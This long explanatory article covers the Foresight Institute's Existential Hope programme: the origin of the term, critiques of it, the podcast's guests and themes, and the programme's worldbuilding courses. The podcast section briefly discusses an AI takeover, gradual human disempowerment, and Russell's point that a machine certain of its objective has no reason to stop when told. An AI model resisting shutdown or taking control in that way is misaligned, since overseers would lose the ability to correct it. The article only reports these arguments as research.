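# The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme and podcast

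## What existential hope means and how it became a programme

Existential Hope is a programme of the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded in 1986. Its staff explore what very good long-term futures could look like and how people might reach them. They produce an interview podcast, run worldbuilding courses and prizes, and publish scenarios. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who were then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

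The programme began as a website of reading lists. Allison Duettmann, then a researcher at Foresight and now its chief executive, launched existentialhope.com in 2018. Moore (2018), writing about the new site for the reasoning-skills website Clearer Thinking, counted 24 pages of resources on subjects from life extension to nuclear war. *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope?*, a later appeal for ideas from a member of the team redesigning the site, called it "long dormant" and announced plans for a hub listing projects, organisations and opportunities. Beatrice Erkers, who came to Foresight from publishing, directs the rebuilt programme and hosts its podcast with Duettmann.

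On 27 February 2023 the two held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, timed to accompany a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good. Ord and the economist Robin Hanson spoke, and participants drafted six scenarios of good futures, which Duettmann and Erkers (2023) published in *Existential Hope Day 2023*. The programme also supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year through Foresight's one-year fellowship, and its newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers. Some of its funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. According to the nonprofit's grant notices, it gave Foresight $1 million in 2023, with Existential Hope as the project of interest, and another $485,000 in 2026 to expand the programme.

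### The 2015 paper

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) arrived at the idea of existential hope while trying to define existential risk in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. People generally agree that an existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so the difficulty is deciding which events count as existential catastrophes.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like this definition for its clarity, but they think it misses cases. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving nobody any chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, farming fails for decades, and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Yet the worst of the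 damage happened when the regime took hold, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more broadly. He counts a risk as existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential for desirable development. By this definition, the catastrophe in this story happens at the takeover, which seems right.

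Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping after the regime takes over. It still seems wrong to deny that the takeover is a catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as to avoid the inescapable one. But if humanity does eventually escape and recover, calling the takeover a catastrophe is odd, because the loss was never permanent. They conclude that the problem arises because potential comes in degrees, and the regime reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

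So they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. "Value" means whatever people care about and want in the world, which leaves most of ethics open, and the probabilities are meant to be objective. Under this definition, entering the regime is a catastrophe even if people later escape it. Losing the remaining chance of escape would be a further catastrophe.

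An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" by joining the Greek prefix *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its older sense of a sudden turn. He wanted a name for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, which he considered the opposite of tragedy. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

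The paper's main example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life on Earth, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Multicellular life and intelligence may have been eucatastrophes too, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count passing any "great filter", Hanson's term for a very improbable step on the way to a lasting civilisation, as a eucatastrophe.

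### An escape in numbers

Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100, permanent tyranny is worth 0, and the future before the takeover is worth 50 in expectation. The regime leaves a 10% chance of escape, which would restore the expected value to 50. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes nine-tenths of the expected value. If people do escape, the expected value rises tenfold, from 5 back to 50, which is an existential eucatastrophe. If the last chance of escape vanishes instead, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is also an existential catastrophe, even though it removes 5 points and the takeover removed 45, because the definition depends on the fraction of value lost.

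A gain this large has to be improbable beforehand, provided that no future has negative value. Write *p* for the chance of the event, *G* for the expected value if it happens and *B* for the expected value if it does not. Before anyone knows which, the expected value is

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

If *B* cannot fall below zero, this sum is at least *pG*, so *G* is at most 1/*p* times the value beforehand. A tenfold gain can have at most a 10% chance, and a doubling at most a 50% chance. The escape reaches this limit because failure is worth nothing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point in words when they say that the future is worth so much less before the great filter than after it because the chance of passing it is small.

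The limit depends on the proviso. Suppose a future worth 100 and a future worth −90 are equally likely. The expected value is 5, and the good outcome would raise it twentyfold, to 100, even though its probability is 50%. Anyone who thinks some futures would be worse than no future at all can therefore believe in eucatastrophes that are both enormous and probable.

Existential hope is an awkward thing to maximise, because a disaster can increase it. Before the takeover, the future had an expected value of 50 and a ceiling of 100, so no event could more than double its value. After the takeover, there was a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten. The takeover created that hope, and the eucatastrophe, when it came, only restored the value lost in the takeover. A person who already expects the future to go very well also has little room for existential hope in this sense, since their estimate already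 includes most of the possible value. Expected value itself should guide decisions, and "eucatastrophe" is a name for some of the ways it can change.

### How much work the concept does

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Greaves largely accepts the definition but makes it a little more exact by requiring the increase to be comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value of humanity's future. Greaves adds the Industrial Revolution to the list of past candidates, and includes the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI among the future ones. Whether any of this matters in practice depends on whether plausible eucatastrophes still lie ahead, how far people can raise their chances, and at what cost. Greaves calls the matter "somewhat open".

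Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested that people were already doing this work. They wrote that some people reduce existential risk by identifying and averting specific threats, while others increase existential hope by steering towards a world that is robustly prepared for whatever obstacles come. Greaves finds the connection between preparedness and hope "obscure", and the criticism seems right. If the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is a more general way of reducing risk.

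The two aims are also hard to separate for a deeper reason. Greaves considers a proposition about the future that is neither nearly certain nor nearly ruled out, and that would make things far better if true than if false. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the proposition is true and 10 if it is false, with extinction at 0, and that the proposition has a 40% chance of being true. The expected value is 46. If the proposition turns out to be true, the value more than doubles, which is a eucatastrophe. If it turns out to be false, more than three-quarters of the value is lost, which is a catastrophe. In such a case, any action that makes the proposition more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

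When the odds are lopsided, only one of the two outcomes would change the expected value much. If the probability of success rises to 95%, the expected value becomes 95.5. Success would then add less than 5%, which is too close to the status quo to be a eucatastrophe. Failure would still be a catastrophe, because it would destroy about nine-tenths of the value. If success is very unlikely, success would be a eucatastrophe, and failure would be what everyone expected.

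The other exception arises because people don't usually think of something failing to happen as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not, so the success may be a eucatastrophe without the failure being a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord rely on the same intuition to defend their term. Their most damaging concession is that the advice to seek eucatastrophes is, "in some ways", not new, because Bostrom's definition measures humanity against the best it could achieve and so already counts failing to achieve a eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. They respond that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to speak of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe that lasts for billions of years. This defends the vocabulary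 but gives no reason to do anything that a careful reader of Bostrom would not already do.

Greaves's paper also raises a problem that matters for hope in particular, which is that people easily mistake good news for a good event. Greaves imagines a permanent dictatorship whose permanence is known only to its inner circle. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future collapses, but it seems wrong to call the discovery a catastrophe, because the harm happened at the takeover. Greaves prefers to judge an event by what it would cause, not by what it would merely reveal. The same distinction applies to hopeful events. Foresight Institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, the newsletter that announced the rebuilt site, reports Peterson's suggestion that reviving a dog after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature) would inspire existential hope. Such a revival might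 speed up research and so improve the future somewhat, but much of the excitement would come from learning that it had been possible all along.

### From a chance to a belief

When Cotton-Barratt shared the paper online, a reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair and would add to an existing confusion with existentialism. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not noticed the problem but did not think it was a reason to drop the term. He explained that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, and that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe" until someone pointed out that most people would see "catastrophe" in the word and assume it meant something bad. He rather liked another reader's suggestion, "existential dream", but thought a dream does not sound like something that can increase or decrease, as a risk can.

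Both worries proved sound. Foresight's relaunch newsletter offered a bounty of 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better word than "eucatastrophe", because people heard it as an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe". The reading that the objector had feared was also on the website from the start. One page that Moore picked out, titled "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", collected Nietzsche, Sartre and other writers on meaninglessness, along with replies to them. Moore described the site's purpose as breaking a cycle of pessimism and paralysis, so hope here meant the opposite of despair.

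The change appears in an interview Duettmann gave at the end of 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*. Duettmann credits Cotton-Barratt and Ord and correctly defines existential hope as the chance of something extremely good, but then adds that "for me really it means that you can ask yourself this question", namely whether you think you can save the future. In Duettmann's view, people who answer no may as well enjoy the time they have, while those who answer yes have opted in and can put their angst aside and get to work. Duettmann also argues that trying and failing would be bad, but that learning too late that one's own idea or skill could have made the difference would be much worse. Elsewhere in the interview, Duettmann asks for a move from pessimism to "at least conditional optimism", the view that good outcomes are possible but not guaranteed.

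The personal question has now become the official definition, so existential hope refers to an attitude rather than, as before, a property of the world. Foresight Institute's *What if the future could actually be good?*, the newsletter's statement of purpose, defines it as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes and does not merely survive.

The newer meaning has some advantages. Sandberg (2018), in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, had already pointed out that hope in the ordinary sense is a mental state and differs from optimism, because a hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get humanity through. Sandberg, who was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, also cites psychological work by Snyder, who treats hope as a sense that one's goals are achievable, together with an ability to find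 routes to them. Measured this way, hope predicted students' academic achievement beyond what intelligence, personality and past results predicted, and among law students it predicted achievement where optimism did not. If the programme wants people to choose careers and start projects, this kind of attitude is more useful to it than a probability. The newer meaning also allows for gradual progress without a sudden turn. And it avoids the arithmetic problem above, since a person can believe that people are able to build a good future and also think that they probably will.

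The student results are weak evidence about hope for civilisation, though, because a student has a good deal of control over an exam grade and one person has very little over the course of civilisation. Sandberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth between hopes for things with a probability and a known route, such as dealing with climate change, and hopes for things that are merely possible, such as one day resurrecting the dead, where nobody knows even how to begin. "We can build a flourishing future" is true in some sense whether the chance is 1% or 90%. Duettmann's argument from regret works for any chance, however slight, so it cannot help anyone choose between projects, whereas a probability can, at least in principle. An organisation may also encourage a belief because it is good for the people who hold it, but the only reason to accept an estimate is its accuracy.

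The scenarios from Existential Hope Day illustrate the looser meaning. One has solarpunk flying e-bike paths over the countryside. Another, "Good Singularity", looks ahead ten years and lists fewer wars, windfall trusts and higher approval ratings for Congress as signs of progress. None of the six includes a probability or an estimate of how much better the world would be than the one people should otherwise expect, so they do not estimate existential hope in the 2015 sense. Duettmann and Erkers had said that the aim was conceptual clarity about what positive futures may look like, and a sketch may be enough for that.

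### MacAskill's case for better futures

A more quantitative argument for looking beyond survival came from outside Foresight in August 2025. In *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research nonprofit Forethought, MacAskill (2025) proposes that the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance that humanity survives the near term and *F*, for "flourishing", is the value of the future if it does. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that a takeover by a valueless superintelligence counts as a failure to survive even if it leaves people alive, because it fixes the future at a value near zero.

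To illustrate the case, suppose that *S* is 80% and that *F* is only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The product is 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. That is 36 times as much, a figure quoted in the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Even raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing every threat to survival.

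This argument depends on *F* being low, and two of the essays argue that it is. One argues that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, and that even common-sense utopias miss almost all of the possible value. The other argues that society is unlikely to converge on that range by default, although trade and compromise between people with different values would help. A third essay addresses the worry that the effects of present efforts will fade over long periods. It argues that some plausible near-term events would have lasting and predictable effects.

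Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 notion of a eucatastrophe covers only large gains, so it leaves out the modest improvements that MacAskill's model counts in full. A jump from 8% to 80% is a tenfold gain, so any single event that would bring it about can have at most a 10% chance today. The small improvement in *F* raises the expected value by only a quarter, which hardly makes it a eucatastrophe, but on these numbers it is worth as much as making survival certain.

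The essays support the Foresight programme's founding complaint that people put far more thought into what to avoid than into what to aim for. But they also give the programme a reason for caution, because if MacAskill is right about common-sense utopias, a future with clean energy, long lives and flying bicycles could still miss out on most of the possible value. MacAskill does not conclude that people should choose one picture of the best future and pursue it. Duettmann agrees on this point, having said in the 2018 interview that there are many conceptions of the good and no need to choose among them yet.

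The argument's weak point is tractability, which Greaves had left open. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill places work on flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He considers it larger in scale and more neglected but probably less tractable, meaning that a given amount of effort may achieve less, and he concedes that if the argument fails, it fails there. MacAskill answers that AI safety and the reduction of biological risks also looked intractable a decade ago, and that concerted effort made them tractable. A sceptical reader of Forethought's newsletter asked in reply whether anyone is safer now. The question is fair, because a field can gain researchers, methods and funding without reducing the danger.

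## The podcast: format, guests and recurring themes

Almost every episode of the Existential Hope podcast is a long interview with one guest. Duettmann and Erkers both host, though Erkers appears to do so more often. Erkers conducted seven of the nine episodes for which the show's feed, Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, lists a single interviewer. The 31 interviews from June 2025 to early April 2026 last between 35 and 86 minutes, with a median of 61. The next eight are all under an hour, with a median of 46 minutes. Episodes came out about three times a month at first and have since come out about twice a month, at irregular intervals.

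Until June 2025 the interviews shared a feed, Foresight Institute Radio, with the organisation's seminars and conference talks. On 5 June Foresight released a trailer for a separate feed, and the next day it added interviews with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher David Pearce and the physicist David Deutsch. The Deutsch interview dated from April 2023. Many older conversations, including one with Toby Ord, are on the original feed, which still carries conference talks of 10 to 17 minutes.

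Foresight publishes a transcript and a list of resources for each episode on the programme's website. Earlier episodes also came with an "art piece", which the notes to *A Vision of Existential Hope for the New Year* mention alongside the transcript. Most of the newer notes have "and more" in place of "art piece".

Episodes since January 2026 have also had chapter lists, which give a good idea of what the hosts regularly ask. The hosts usually start with how the guest came to the work, and later ask how listeners could get involved. Recent interviews often end with quick questions about a technology the guest wishes existed, what they would otherwise be doing, and the best advice they ever received. The question about advice comes up in seven of the eight interviews after early April.

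Several guests also describe their "existential hope vision". The word "eucatastrophe", for an event that greatly raises the future's expected value, appears in none of the 39 episode descriptions from the feed's launch to the interview with the computer scientist Ant Rowstron. Guests can answer the newer question, about their vision, by describing a good world without naming an event or its probability. The philosopher SJ Beard took almost four minutes to answer, while Spencer Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, took 35 seconds. Some guests describe good futures at more length earlier in the conversation.

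### What the episodes are about

By 5 December 2026 the new show had 46 interviews, counting those on its feed and the newest ones listed by the Foresight Institute. The table sorts them by main subject.

| Main subject | Interviews | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software and self-driving cars | 12 | Aguirre, Arbesman, Brammer and Vora, Critch, Duvenaud, Labenz, Lanier, Lundblad, Miller, Rowstron, Russell, White |
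| Economic growth, energy and industry | 7 | Boemeke, Bowman, Canal, Crawford, Holman, O'Shaughnessy, Pinker |
| Governance | 6 | Griffin, Hawkins, Johar, Lent, Shea, Tang |
| Values, communities and careers | 6 | Beard, Gát, Gorlin, Greenberg, Moorhouse, van Putten |
| Biology and health | 4 | Baker, Carolan, Jepsen, Proal |
| Minds and animals | 4 | Eagleman, Li, Pearce, Zander |
| How science works and who pays for it | 4 | Chou, Deutsch, Gamick, Nielsen |
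| Stories about the future | 3 | Diamandis, Finn, Liu |

Some of these choices are debatable, and the table probably understates the interest in AI. Another eight episodes, on subjects from protein design to dating, have AI in their titles, which brings the total to 20 of the 46.

The show's description also lists nanotechnology, longevity and space as topics. No episode is mainly about space or longevity, and the closest to nanotechnology is an interview with the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs new proteins and hopes to build molecular machines from them. All four interviews on biology and health came out by early November 2025. Interviews on governance have become more common, with one among the first 31 interviews and five among the latest 15.

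### Technology or institutions

In February 2026, Marc Canal, a senior fellow at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, gave one of the show's most definite forecasts. Canal's book *A Century of Plenty* describes a world in which the poorest country in 2100 is as rich as Switzerland is today. Canal argues that this would take economic growth similar to that of the past 20 years, and cites the past century's progress as evidence. In 1925 one in five children in Spain died before age five, and global life expectancy has since risen by 40 years. Canal thinks the main constraint now is whether people believe in progress, rather than a shortage of resources.

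This is harder than the average growth rate suggests. In a country with a tenth of Switzerland's present income per person, income per person would have to grow by about 3.2% a year to reach that level by 2100. A country with a fiftieth would need about 5.4%, which very few countries have sustained for even half that long. So the forecast depends on the poorest places growing unusually fast, and a record of worldwide progress is weak evidence that they will. On the Foresight Institute's episode list, *Podcasts*, the interview's title nevertheless refers to "22 Stats That Prove Global Prosperity by 2100 is Possible".

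Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is more concerned with who gains. According to MIT, he and Erkers discussed findings from *Power and Progress*, which he wrote with the economist Simon Johnson, and how to steer technology towards empowering people rather than sidelining them. *Power and Progress* argues that better machines do not raise wages by themselves. Machines that only replace workers reduce demand for their labour, while machines that give workers new and useful tasks increase it. Which kind companies build depends partly on who has the power to choose. If this is right, average income could reach Canal's target while many workers gain little.

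Other guests expect more from technology itself. The inventor Pablos Holman wants talented people to leave apps and advertising for energy, shipping, manufacturing and food, and hopes that abundant energy will end global conflict. Cheap energy might well remove one cause of war, but people also fight over territory, religion and who should rule. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that technology has steadily given people more control over their lives. His "solutionism" means taking risks seriously while trusting people's ability to solve problems.

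Yet several of the show's examples suggest that putting inventions to use often depends on institutions. Isabelle Boemeke, who campaigns for nuclear power, thinks public fear and political resistance have held back a technology that already works. Sam Bowman, editor of the magazine *Works in Progress*, asks whether fixing housing, transport and energy would do more for growth than new technology, and points to Madrid's cheap metro expansion and neighbourhood-led zoning reform in Houston. Dorothy Chou, who spent nine years running public engagement at Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem in biology. Working out the shape of one protein used to take a doctoral student about four years, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of 200 million. Biotech investment still fell, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of the interview. Chou blames funders whose timelines do not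 fit biology's.

These cases are a good argument for reform where the technology exists, but a much weaker one for diseases that nobody knows how to treat. Those diseases would first need new technology, such as Baker's proteins or the brain implants and gene therapies that Jacques Carolan funds at ARIA, a British research agency.

Institutions are also hard to reform. Taylor Dee Hawkins, who campaigns in Australia for longer-term government, blames political short-termism on incentives more than on bad leaders. Hawkins reports that people who disagree about the present give much more similar answers when asked what they want for their communities in 50 years. That is encouraging, but people can agree about a distant future without giving anything up, and they may disagree again when reaching it requires sacrifices.

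### Whether people keep their influence

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was the guest for the episode on gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper he co-wrote, argues that people could lose control of their civilisation step by step, without any machine having to seize power, even if engineers learned to make AI do what its users want. In the interview he doubts that liberal societies would last once nobody needed human labour, and considers how to design institutions that protect people even when incentives do not.

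One popular answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Duvenaud worries that people would "Goodhart" it into absurdity by aiming at whatever the scheme measured until the measure no longer served its purpose. Duvenaud also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if the payment were people's only income, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their own group more, and many would feel forced to become full-time activists. The resources that support one person might instead run millions of digital beings that seemed more deserving, so keeping "legacy" humans could start to look irresponsible. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud adds that aligning AI with humanity may become unpopular.

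Duvenaud compares humanity's position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison illustrates a loss of power better than a loss of everything, because many landed families stayed rich for generations.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft Research, also considers a basic income unstable but is more hopeful about the alternative. He regards AI as a collaboration among the people whose data went into it, and proposes paying them for their contributions. People could then earn a living from new kinds of creative work. This would give them bargaining power that a government payment does not, but only while AI still depends on their contributions. Duvenaud assumes a world in which it no longer does, so the two disagree mainly about whether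 human contributions will stay valuable.

Canal's position is closer to Lanier's. Although 57% of working hours could be automated, Canal advises people to favour "messy" jobs. Rowstron's interview gives a reason to doubt that those jobs will be safe for long. ARIA chose 12 teams from 245 applications and gave them nine months to build AI scientists, systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and carry them out without continuous human direction. Rowstron also discusses how to train AI on the tacit, hands-on knowledge that only human scientists now have, which is much of what makes laboratory work messy.

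Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a technical reason why people might keep some control over AI. His episode, one of the newest, is titled "The safest AI might be one that doesn't know what we want". In an earlier interview with Aventine, Russell argued for programming a fundamental uncertainty into superintelligent machines, including uncertainty about what people want from them. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to stop when told to, whereas an uncertain one can treat the objection as evidence that it has misunderstood.

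A machine can sometimes do better for its user by deferring than by acting at once. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine leaves the decision to the user, and the user knows which case is true and vetoes the bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

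But users make mistakes. If the user judges wrongly with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 40%. Now suppose the machine becomes 95% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the machine should ask only if the user is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this simple model, people lose influence as the machine learns more about them, unless their judgement improves too. Russell's proposal may make AI safer without addressing Duvenaud's concern about what happens to people when AI works as intended.

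Other guests disagree about how much an AI needs to know about human values. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, considers the search for the "best" values a philosophical trap and would settle for basic agreement about good and bad behaviour. Thorsten Zander, who builds non-invasive devices that read mental states from brain signals, wants to give AI continuous feedback from people's brains. Zander thinks this may be the most concrete route to alignment. This feedback would supply far more information than ratings do, but people would not always endorse their first reactions after thinking about them. Zander warns that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate people.

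### Animals and other minds

When the hosts, Duettmann and Erkers, interviewed each other in a special episode for the new year of 2025, they suggested that picturing the world of 2045 could help people create better futures now. They also discussed expanding the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, and suggested that neurotechnology could deepen empathy, even with animals. But the neuroscientist David Eagleman, a guest in March 2026, thinks direct communication between brains probably won't help people understand each other.

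Constance Li, a physician who became an animal welfare advocate, founded Sentient Futures, which tries to ensure that AI and other new technologies improve animals' lives. Li argues that AI will affect trillions of animals and that almost nobody is discussing this. Li thinks AI could make factory farming better or worse, depending on the choices people make now. In precision livestock farming, for example, cameras and sensors monitor each animal, and farmers can use them to improve its welfare or only its productivity. Li also discusses genetics, attempts to communicate with other species, and the possibility that artificial minds may matter morally.

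Sick animals are often unproductive, so farmers already have some reason to use sensors for welfare. The harder cases are those where suffering is profitable, such as crowding. Better monitoring could help a farm pack in more animals before losses begin. Li's best case therefore seems to need rules or buyers that reward welfare, which returns to the argument about institutions.

### How far the hosts press

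The hosts raise obstacles and criticisms. They asked Hawkins for the sharpest criticisms of the work and for cases where long-term thinking goes wrong. They and Jan-Willem van Putten, who helps people move into socially useful careers, spent five minutes discussing whether such ambition is only for the privileged. The interview with Canal spends about 11 minutes on challenges to progress, mostly falling birth rates. In Li's interview, the chapter on the biggest hurdles, funding and attention, lasts less than a minute and a half.

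Chapter titles can show that a difficulty came up, but not how hard the host pursued it. Many of the obstacles are ones that the guest's own project exists to overcome, so discussing them tends to support the guest's case. In the interview with Peter Diamandis, who runs prizes for ambitious technology, one chapter is on how to "counter the anti-tech narrative", which assumes that the narrative is mistaken. An earlier chapter, however, tests the guest's own claim by covering what to measure in ten years to know whether a prize for optimistic science fiction had worked.

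The format also means that guests who disagree don't debate each other. Beard thinks that aiming for a "happy ever after" may be dangerous and prefers to improve the world one generation at a time. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, wants to aim for "viatopia", a stable state from which a great future becomes very likely. The hosts raised this contrast with Beard, but Moorhouse had appeared five months earlier and could not reply.

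Some guests also have ties to the programme. Moorhouse is one of its fellows. Anthony Aguirre, who argues for keeping AI as a tool, leads the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund the programme. Erkers gave a talk at the workshop that Duvenaud discusses in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. These ties may help the hosts ask informed questions, but a debate with a committed opponent would test a guest's hopes more rigorously.

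## Worldbuilding: the method, the projects and the argument for them

Worldbuilding is a way to check whether the parts of an imagined good world fit together, which a podcast guest can skip when describing one in half a minute. The word comes from fiction, where an author works out the history, economy and customs of an invented place. In Foresight Institute's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, which announces an online course, Erkers describes worldbuilding as the structured design of plausible future scenarios. The programme's courses set a year, 2045 at first and 2035 more recently. Learners decide which technologies exist by then and work out how people govern themselves, earn a living and spend their days.

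Backcasting connects this picture to the present. People start from a future they want and ask what would have to happen just before it, then before that, until they reach something a person could do now. Forecasters instead start from today and ask what is likely to happen. The energy researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, while studying how a society could reach an energy system it had chosen.

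### One world, worked backwards

Cities of Orare won the programme's challenge to imagine the world of 2045. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes it as a world where AI-powered prediction markets called Orare amplify people's collective intelligence. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents means traders collectively think the event has about a 70% chance. Robin Hanson, who spoke at Existential Hope Day, has long proposed that governments use such markets to choose policies.

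Suppose that in 2045 city councils consult these markets before every major decision. One possible route back to the present, not necessarily the winners' own, goes like this:

- For councils to rely on the markets in 2045, voters would have to trust them. By about 2040 the markets would need a long public record of beating the councils' own forecasts.
- To build up that record, some cities would have to start trials by the early 2030s, on questions with answers anyone can check. One might be whether shops would take more money if the city built a tramline.
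- Before any trial, someone would have to design one whose results mean something.

The design is hard to get right because it can make a useless tramline look beneficial. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the council builds the tramline with 80% probability in a boom and 20% in a slump. With or without the tramline, shop takings rise with 70% probability in a boom and 30% in a slump. Well-informed traders would still put the chance of higher takings at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% if the council builds, and at 38% if it does not. The tramline seems to add 24 percentage points because the council is more likely to build in a boom.

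If a lottery settled the decision instead, both figures would be 50%. So the exercise ends with a specific task for today, which is to persuade a few cities to settle some close decisions by lottery and publish the markets' record. Nothing in the original picture of 2045 suggested this task, and finding such tasks is the best reason to work backwards.

A detailed, coherent world is worth exploring, but its coherence is a poor reason to expect it. Each added detail makes the world easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario has ten independent features and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is only about 11%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that even professional forecasters make the mistake of rating a more detailed scenario as more likely. They asked one group to estimate the probability that the United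 States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although the second event cannot be more probable than the first.

### The courses and prizes

The 2045 challenge was part of an online course that Foresight ran in 2024. Participants worked on climate change, the risks of AI and the ethics of new technologies. They also heard from speakers including Duettmann, who spoke in *On Existential Hope & Existential Risk*. In Rising Choir, the world that came second, advanced AI and robots are part of everyday life. The Future of Life Institute held a similar worldbuilding competition in 2022.

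The programme's most practical event was a hackathon held with the Future of Life Institute in San Francisco on 5 and 6 February 2024. *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) reports that 61 people, including mentors and judges, tried to design institutions for transformative AI. They took "transformative" to mean changing the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

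In the first phase, participants listed 36 goals and voted on groups of them. Global governance and cooperation came first with 40 votes, followed by the ethical and safe development of AI with 31 and human potential and agency with 26. Participants also looked for gaps in what existing institutions do. In the second phase, they chose nine goals, formed teams, and had others look for weaknesses in their designs. In the third, each team built a small prototype, such as a policy draft or a survey, and planned how to turn it into a working institution, with a rough timeline and budget.

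Six judges, three of them from the two organising institutes, scored each design from 1 to 100 on its likely impact, its feasibility and the quality of its prototype. The Flourishing Foundation won $10,000 for a plan to measure how AI products affect well-being and to certify the good ones. The two runners-up, the Global Deliberation Coordinator and the Scenario Planning Institution, received $5,000 each. The first would run worldwide discussions and decision-making on AI and other pressing issues, and the second would study possible AI futures that get too little attention. The other six designs ranged from a body that standardises safety tests to an open-source operating system for brain implants and similar devices.

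The winning team wanted its certificate to reflect "community preferences for well-being", but people often prefer products that do them little good. A rating based on preferences could therefore reward the apps that the foundation hoped to improve, a problem the prototype would need to address. The team's proposed research on well-being metrics would help only if the metrics took precedence over what users say they like.

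Since February 2025 the programme has also offered a free Udemy course that Foresight made with the Future of Life Institute. It takes about an hour and a half and requires no technical background. Among the twelve guest lecturers, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner discusses who decides AI's future, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer discusses storytelling. Another lecture covers red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own plan to find its flaws.

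Learners who finished the course could enter the AI Futures Challenge, which Existential Hope announced on 12 May 2026. It offered $5,000 for the best overall world and five prizes of $1,000, for the best visuals, technology, institution, transformed sector and most inspiring vision. Entries closed on 30 June, and the programme's team planned to announce the winners in mid-July. The *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page lists four criteria:

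- **Imagination:** the world offers something new.
- **Ambition grounded in reality:** someone could trace a path to it from today.
- **Coherence:** technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together.
- **Hopefulness:** the future is good enough to build towards without seeming naive.

Entrants could use AI tools, which makes a polished world much weaker evidence that its author has thought it through. One safeguard would be to ask finalists what would go wrong if a single part of their world failed.

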